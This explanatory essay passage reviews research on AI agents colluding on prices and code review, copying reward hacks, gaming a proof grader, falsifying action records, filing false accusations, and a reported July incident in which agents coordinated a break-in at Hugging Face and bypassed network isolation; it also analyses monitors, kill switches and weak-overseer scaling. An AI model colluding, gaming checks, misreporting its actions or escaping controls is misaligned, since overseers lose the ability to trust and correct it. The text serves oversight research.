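A regulator can't tell from high prices alone whether the agents are enforcing a cartel. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that a cartel needs a threat: if one firm undercuts, the other must respond with price cuts that make undercutting unprofitable. Without that threat, the agents may have misread their market. The two cases need different remedies, because an agent that has misread its market might need better information more than a fine.

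Reading what the agents write is not enough either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models in markets with two and three sellers. The most collusive model accurately reported its aim to cooperate. The model whose written reasoning best matched how it set prices also charged more than the competitive price.

Garra then tried three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1, measuring prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. With the wording that encouraged high prices, agents averaged 0.57. A warning that someone was monitoring the market lowered this to 0.24, and damages that grew with the size and duration of the overcharging lowered it to 0.08. The agents never saw the damages formula, only that high prices earned less, and their notes show no clear sign that they noticed a regulator. Adding a third seller that charged random prices near the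 competitive level pushed the agents' prices below that level, though a new seller also brings ordinary competition. Each result comes from only seven runs.

### When collusion has already formed

Penalties had much less effect in an experiment that applied them after the agents had started colluding. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), two agents check each other's programming work. They may approve work only after reading its complete log, but a message holds 200 characters and even a short log has about 2,000. An agent earns 10 points for a correct verdict, and since most of the work is sound, approving it usually earns the points.

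Cahyono waited until a pair had twice approved each other's work in breach of the rule, saved the pair's history, and restarted it under different conditions. The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents broke the rule, for 15 pairs of each model:

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
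| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Rewards stop and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unexplained penalty had no statistically significant effect. Naming the violation changed one model's behavior a lot and the others' little. A heavier penalty might have had more effect, because this one only cancelled the 10 points for approving sound work. Garra's agents also faced damages from the start and could lower a price gradually, whereas Cahyono's already had a settled habit and could only choose yes or no.

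Replacing one of the two agents often failed to end collusion while the rewards continued. When a GPT-6-Luna colluder remained, collusion formed within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs with two new agents. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the new agent ran on a different model. A developer who stops only the agent it caught may therefore leave another that soon colludes with a new partner.

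Removing the cause, a rule the agents could not satisfy, worked best. When Cahyono planted faulty work but let the agents send complete logs, colluding agents approved the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Many of the July agents had similarly faced tasks they could not complete. A developer can check for impossible rules before designing any punishment. The experiment also supports Drexler's concern about memory, though deleting only part of the agents' memory was usually not enough.

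### How cheating spreads through a team

Catching a cheat may do little good if other agents have already seen how the cheat works. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Every agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, one of which required a wrong answer. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task.

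Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check marked as accepted or rejected. Among those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Among agents that saw no example, adding one sentence explaining that the check accepts code that passes the visible tests raised the number that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68.

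Vaid then showed agents the same cheat with different labels, and most copied it even when the record marked it as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw the results then cheated. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw an added line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Because the line reported both, the effect of the penalty alone is unknown.

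Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat looks like permission, and any visible cheat shows agents how to pass when honest code could not. The second explains why rejection protected so little, since agents could still learn the method from a rejected cheat. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might help, but Vaid did not test this.

Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came before the system's automatic check had accepted a cheat. When the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

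In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents also cheated on a second problem with no example in view, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rate was 39%.

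Four fifths of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and behavior differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Copying is also simpler than collusion. The agents made no pact and had no partner to betray, so a reward for betrayal would have had little effect. Hiding the method might do more.

### A duty that nobody takes up

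A team of AI agents can let harm through without cheating. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

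Teams of a manager and eight programmers made worse choices than a single agent. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team built it. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the last two. Greater capability did not mean a larger gap on other work, though. When the agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

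The researchers tried several ways to make the teams safer. In some, the agents reviewed each other's work, with or without special attention to safety. In others, every programmer either had a duty to report safety concerns to the manager or was responsible for the safety of the whole program. None of these reliably closed the gap. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task, but not consistently.

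The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out what safety required of the whole program, and for one named programmer, the safety lead, to take charge of meeting it, with the power to change anyone's files. Naming a safety lead without the document was the next best option for sepsis, while the document alone helped modestly and unevenly. In a separate exercise on writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead brought Claude Opus 4.1 teams above the standard of a single agent.

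Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm or try to fix it. These differences accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap but explained the news gap less well. A duty to report does nothing if each agent examines only its own part and never sees the harm. The many critics Drexler proposes would face this problem too, unless one of them had the job of checking the whole. But an agent with that much power would be an obvious target for a coalition.

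### Agents as informers

When agents see misconduct, many will report it without payment. In *Import AI 472*, Clark describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on 71 mathematics problems. The agents shared a message board and a library of successful proofs. Their instructions warned that the organisers would detect any attempt to get around the checking and give it no credit.

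In just under an hour the agents solved 37 problems. One of them then found a trick with mathematical notation that fooled the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get credit for the other 34. Nine agents used the trick readily. Five hesitated before joining in, some because they saw that cheating worked and thought the warning was a bluff, others because cheating agents kept beating them to problems they were trying to solve honestly. Another 62 never noticed the trick.

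The remaining 24 agents refused to cheat and raised the alarm. They filed bug reports, warned others and proposed repairs, and one stopped proving theorems in protest. The cheating continued because nobody was monitoring the complaints channel and the agents could not challenge a false proof or remove it from the library. This was a single run, so the proportions could easily differ in another. But this run had plenty of informers, and paying them would not have helped without someone to act on their reports.

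Acting on every report creates a different problem. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report each other in three simulated settings: marketing on social media, competition between chatbots, and fishing in a shared lake. Half the agents followed the rules, and the other half ran on a model the researchers had trained on unrelated bad material, such as wrong medical advice. Under the simplest system, any report removed the accused agent.

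In the marketing and chatbot settings, the badly trained agents falsely accused their competitors, although nobody had taught them to. The system removed honest agents nearly as fast as rule-breakers. In the fishing setting, the same kind of agent reported mostly real violations, because overfishing by one agent reduced the others' catch. The agents' reports were more truthful where the truth served their interests, as a mechanism designer would hope.

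To punish false accusers, Ye and Steinhardt had a small AI model check each report and removed the accuser if the report failed. This worked very well against some agents instructed to abuse the system, but with the badly trained chatbot agents it did worse than removing agents at random, partly because honest agents also make mistakes.

A gentler system reduced the weight of an agent's future reports. Every agent starts with a weight of 2/3, enough to trigger a check on its own. Each accurate report raises the weight slightly. Each false one lowers it, and takes more accurate reports to make up for than the one before. If *v* is the number of accurate reports and *f* the number of false ones, the weight is (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*)), where *k* sets how harsh the system is. With *k* at 3, an agent's record works out as follows:

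| False reports so far | Weight with no accurate reports | Accurate reports needed to regain 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 36 |

An honest agent can recover from one mistake, but a habitual liar soon needs others to back its accusations. The system came first or second among the five tested in 11 of 12 setups. It requires agents to keep the same identity, because an agent that returned under a new name would get its starting weight back.

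### Deposits for agents

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, come closest to applying blockchain methods directly. They designed a scheme for robots, self-driving vehicles and other AI agents that act in the physical world. Each agent puts down a deposit when it joins. The first to expose a pact collects the deposits of the other members, and an agent that files a false report loses a second deposit. A ring signature hides the informer's identity by proving that someone in a group wrote a message without revealing who. Liu and colleagues report that the scheme suppressed collusion in simulations and with physical machines.

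Their proof that informing always pays assumes that agents care only about payoffs. It also requires large deposits. The reward for exposing a pact of two is a single deposit, so that deposit must exceed the most the pact could earn one member. In the worst case, this is half the profit from all the work available. If ten agents share 1,000 tasks that earn $1 each, an honest agent expects to make $100 but must deposit $500.

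*Tempting the Agent* (2026), a theoretical study of markets in which AI agents have no lasting identity, points out that locking up that much money has a cost, because the owner could have lent it out or traded with it. A deposit therefore makes honest work more expensive, which can offset part of the deterrent if the cost is high enough.

### Testing Buterin's idea directly

The agents in most of these experiments had few ways to resist enforcement. The Cournot firms could not interfere with the program that fined them, whereas some of the July agents falsified records of what they had done. The experiments also applied penalties to models that had already been trained, so they could not show whether training on the same penalties would teach models to cheat more subtly, as Christiano fears. The results apply best to real deployments where a company gives an agent a measurable goal, such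 as profit, and prevents the agent from tampering with enforcement.

A direct test would give agents a real opportunity to collude and vary only the tools that Buterin borrows from blockchains. It could use the earlier example, in which five agents vote on a sixth agent's code and may trade approvals with it, but with faulty code on both sides. Researchers would compare public votes with secret ones, rewards for private reports with no rewards, and fixed penalties with penalties that grow with the number of offenders. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in collusion from 40% of groups to 20%, they would need about 80 groups for each of the eight combinations, or 640 in all.

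The researchers should plant the faults themselves, so that they can measure collusion separately from whatever triggers the penalties. Some groups should receive only sound code, to show how often agents make false accusations. Part of the test should use agents with no instructions to earn points or money, and part should use agents that share a single score. If the tools worked only on agents told to maximise their own points, they would suit trading agents but would not have stopped the July attack. In a final version, the researchers could leave a weakness in a decoy copy of the reporting system and see whether the agents exploit it to identify informers.

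## Can weaker overseers stop stronger AI agents?

In most of those experiments, a program enforced the rules, much as a blockchain does, so nobody had to notice a violation or decide how to respond. Overseeing AI agents in real use still depends on a person or a weaker model being able to detect trouble in time, assess it correctly and act on it. The July attack on Hugging Face shows how each of these can fail.

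### The agents that objected

According to *Buterin'den yapay zeka güvenliği için kripto önerisi*, the agents that objected to the attack had no authority to stop the test or take the matter to a responsible person. OpenAI confirms the objections. Some agents looked at the message board, called the activity unethical and left it alone. A few took destructive steps to stop a transfer of private data. One agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner and asked the others to consent or veto, and another agent vetoed it.

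Wijk and colleagues found that this veto held only because the agent that proposed the email chose to respect it. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and went ahead when none replied. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because its next step was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and carried on.

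Refusals barely slowed the group. Of 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined it, so when one agent refused, hundreds of others were left to do its share. The Cooperative AI Foundation concludes more generally that safe behaviour in individual agents often fails to carry over to a group.

It is less clear whether the objectors could have reached a person. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that alerted a human or thought about doing so. They found three to six that thought about it and none that tried. Some decided it was not their task. Others said they had no user to tell, but did not look for another route. Some took their concerns to the message board, as if it were in charge. The agents might therefore have almost never used a private line to an overseer unless OpenAI had also trained them to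 report.

Neither the objections nor OpenAI's oversight ended the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators don't know why, but suspect an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### Where the hundredfold figure comes from

Drexler reportedly credited a later monitoring system with a hundredfold drop. OpenAI did publish a similar figure, but for a different safeguard. The mistake may be Drexler's or the reporter's.

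After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model working on ExploitGym breaks into computer systems outside its task. OpenAI says in its technical report that, in preliminary experiments, using the instructions and surrounding software, or harness, of its coding product Codex could reduce this tendency to less than 1% of the baseline. The baseline model had the shorter, general instructions that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. OpenAI's shorter account names ChatGPT's instructions and harness instead of Codex's. In either case, the change affects what the model tries to do, and nothing monitors the model while it works.

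OpenAI wrote that the tendency "can" fall this far, which suggests a favourable case rather than an average. It gave no absolute rates. If 10% of 20,000 agents broke into something under the baseline, a hundredfold drop would still leave 20 that did, and in July one agent's discovery quickly became available to all the others. The test counted break-ins, not collusion, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards work.

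Even so, the result is surprising, because a written ban barely reduced collusion in the market experiment. The July agents also had written rules, which allowed only the intended weakness and warned that any other route would fail, but they spent days looking for ways around those rules. Something in the Codex set-up evidently works better, but OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so its figure doesn't show which change made the difference.

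OpenAI tested its monitors separately. In a system called auto-review, a second model checks actions that need special permission before they run. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript that OpenAI tried. Another monitor reads the agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI says that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But this was a generous test, because OpenAI had already used its investigation of the attack to make the reasoning monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

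A monitor also needs accurate records, and the two accounts seem to conflict on whether the records were accurate. OpenAI reports that it saw attempts to falsify actions, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found falsified actions in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The accounts may refer to different logs.

### Warning, refusing and stopping

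The hundredfold figure therefore doesn't support the Turkish report's conclusion that monitors need the power to stop a process, but the history of the attack does. An overseer may have the power to warn, to refuse to do its own part, or to stop the whole process, and each power has different requirements.

OpenAI had a warning two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. On 27 June, a security tool detected unusual scanning of OpenAI's internal network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an internal system as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. That advice looks like a bad mistake in hindsight, though the staff may have found it hard to tell a serious problem from normal behavior, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack.

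Refusing takes much less, because an agent only has to stop working and its developer has to avoid training away its tendency to refuse. But a refusal protects the outcome only when the other agents can't proceed without the one that refuses. If a program can't run until a particular reviewer approves it, that reviewer can block it alone. In July the agents were interchangeable, so any one agent's refusal did little to stop the others.

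To stop everything, an overseer needs a switch that the agents can't reach, permission to use it quickly, and a rule for doubtful cases. After the attack, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Center for AI Safety, it would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. That ability would be useful, but the test continued on 27 June because of a judgement that nobody needed to stop it.

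OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also aims to notify them within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging activity, and is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

An hour is a quick response time for people but a slow one against agents. On 11 July, Hugging Face's passwords and access keys appeared on the message board 26 minutes after the first leak of its internal settings. The agents first ran their own commands on its servers 11 hours later, so a pause within the hour would have come too late to stop the leak but in time to prevent most of the damage.

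### What false alarms cost

A rule that favours stopping works only if false alarms are rare. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents a day, of which 10 are doing something dangerous. Its monitor catches nine of the 10, but also flags some harmless agents:

| Harmless agents flagged | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
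| 0.01% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

Even if a monitor wrongly flags only 1% of harmless agents, 11 of every 12 alerts are false. Stopping one agent after an alert may still make sense, because the company loses only that agent's work. It is worthwhile whenever the harm avoided is more than about 11 times the loss from a needless stop. But if every alert stopped all 10,000 agents, the company would have to shut down about every 13 minutes. If staff instead spent 30 minutes checking each alert, the checks would take more than 54 hours of work a day.

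The company could borrow the idea behind Ethereum's correlation penalty and stop everything only when many alerts arrive together. At the 1% rate, about four false alerts come in each hour, so 20 in one hour would almost never happen by chance. An attack by 700 agents would produce about 630. But false alarms can share a cause too. A new batch of tasks that merely resembles hacking could set off hundreds at once. The rule would also miss the first agent to find a way out, when stopping it would do the most good.

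Giving the agents themselves a stop button raises the same problem. Suppose 1,200 agents each have a one in 1,000 chance of pressing it by mistake on a given day. If one press is enough, there is a 70% chance of a needless shutdown each day. If the system waits for five agents to press it, a needless shutdown happens about once every four months. But in July only three to six agents considered telling a human, so five might not have pressed the button.

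### When the agents are stronger than the overseer

The AI agents that read the transcripts for Wijk and colleagues made mistakes. One search found 10 cases of agents considering alerting a human, but at least four were false alarms. Other searches missed falsified records. Copies of the reviewing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack, and the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When it described one agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face project under an innocent label, it did not make clear that this was deception.

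These problems should get worse as the gap in ability between agents and their overseers grows. To estimate how much worse, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models oversight as a game between players of unequal ability and rates them with Elo, the chess rating system. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in 11.

Each model has a general rating and a separate one for the oversight game. A model below a certain general ability can't play the game at all, and small improvements don't help it. Above that level its game rating rises steadily until it reaches a ceiling, where more intelligence makes no further difference. The same gap in general ability can therefore be decisive in one game and matter much less in another. After checking the method on a version of Nim, a simple strategy game, the study applied it to four others. These are its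 estimates for a gap of 400 points in general ability:

| Game | What it involves | Overseer's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Arguing over the right answer in front of a judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Finding the liars in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Finding a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseeing a model in a simulated conflict | 9.4% |

The estimates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Smaller steps make each check easier, but a single failure makes the whole chain fail. Suppose the overseer has a built-in advantage of 400 points, perhaps because the flaws it looks for are easier to find than to hide. Overseeing a model 400 points stronger in one step then succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points raise this to 58%, but four steps lower it to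 52% and eight to 37%. Without the advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps 6%.

An overseer with a 10% chance of catching each hidden flaw can still be useful if an agent has to hide many. With 20 flaws and independent checks, the overseer would find at least one 88% of the time. But a weak overseer may miss all 20 for the same reason, and a single undetected flaw is enough to cause some harms.

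The July agents were easier to oversee than the opponents in these games. They thought constantly about fooling the automatic scorer and getting past security checks, but rarely about hiding from people, and they wrote their plans down openly. This helps explain why OpenAI's reasoning monitor did so well on the old transcripts. That openness may not last. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that the most capable models are becoming harder to oversee.

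### What automatic rules can replace

A fixed rule applies the same way every time, and an agent can't argue its way past it. It suits harms that are visible in the action itself, such as connecting to a forbidden address or spending more than a set budget. The rule can be far simpler than the agent if the agent can't bypass or rewrite it. In July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through an internal service that supplied software. OpenAI now requires two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk code, so that a single failure doesn't let an agent out.

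Time limits need no judgement either. OpenAI found that the longer agents could work on a task, the more likely they were to join the message board. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 that its models had never solved, so a limit would have cut short a lot of fruitless and increasingly reckless effort. The sudden end of so many runs on 12 July shows how much a crude stop can achieve. But by then, the agent that started the main board had handed its notes to a successor with the same task and a larger budget. A company that relied on time limits would also have to clear any shared storage, and it would lose some long, difficult work that was going well.

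A developer could also make every long run pause at fixed times until a person renews it. A slow overseer would then not have to act faster than the agents, because they would stop if the overseer did nothing. This is probably the closest AI oversight can come to a blockchain's automatic enforcement, though the overseer could still renew a harmful run that looks harmless.

Rules work poorly when a permitted action serves a harmful purpose. The agents built their first message board in May using login details that OpenAI had given them. They didn't exploit any weakness, so they would not have broken a rule against unauthorised access.

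An automatic check can even reward the harm. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to make a post on a mock social network show a particular time, but the tools OpenAI provided couldn't set it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that also assess how a model completed its task. This is a reasonable response, but it relies on judgement again, so the grader may miss something or the model may fool it.

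Fixed rules often can't detect collusion. If a reviewing agent approves faulty code as a favour, its approval looks just like an honest one and breaks no rule about access, spending or time. The system can require a second approval, but a fixed rule can't detect whether the second reviewer is colluding too. Fixed rules also can't detect that a safety report leaves out a known flaw, or that several agents have secretly agreed to get a piece of research wrong. An overseer has to understand the work well enough to find these faults, and overseers weaker than the agents are least reliable at this.
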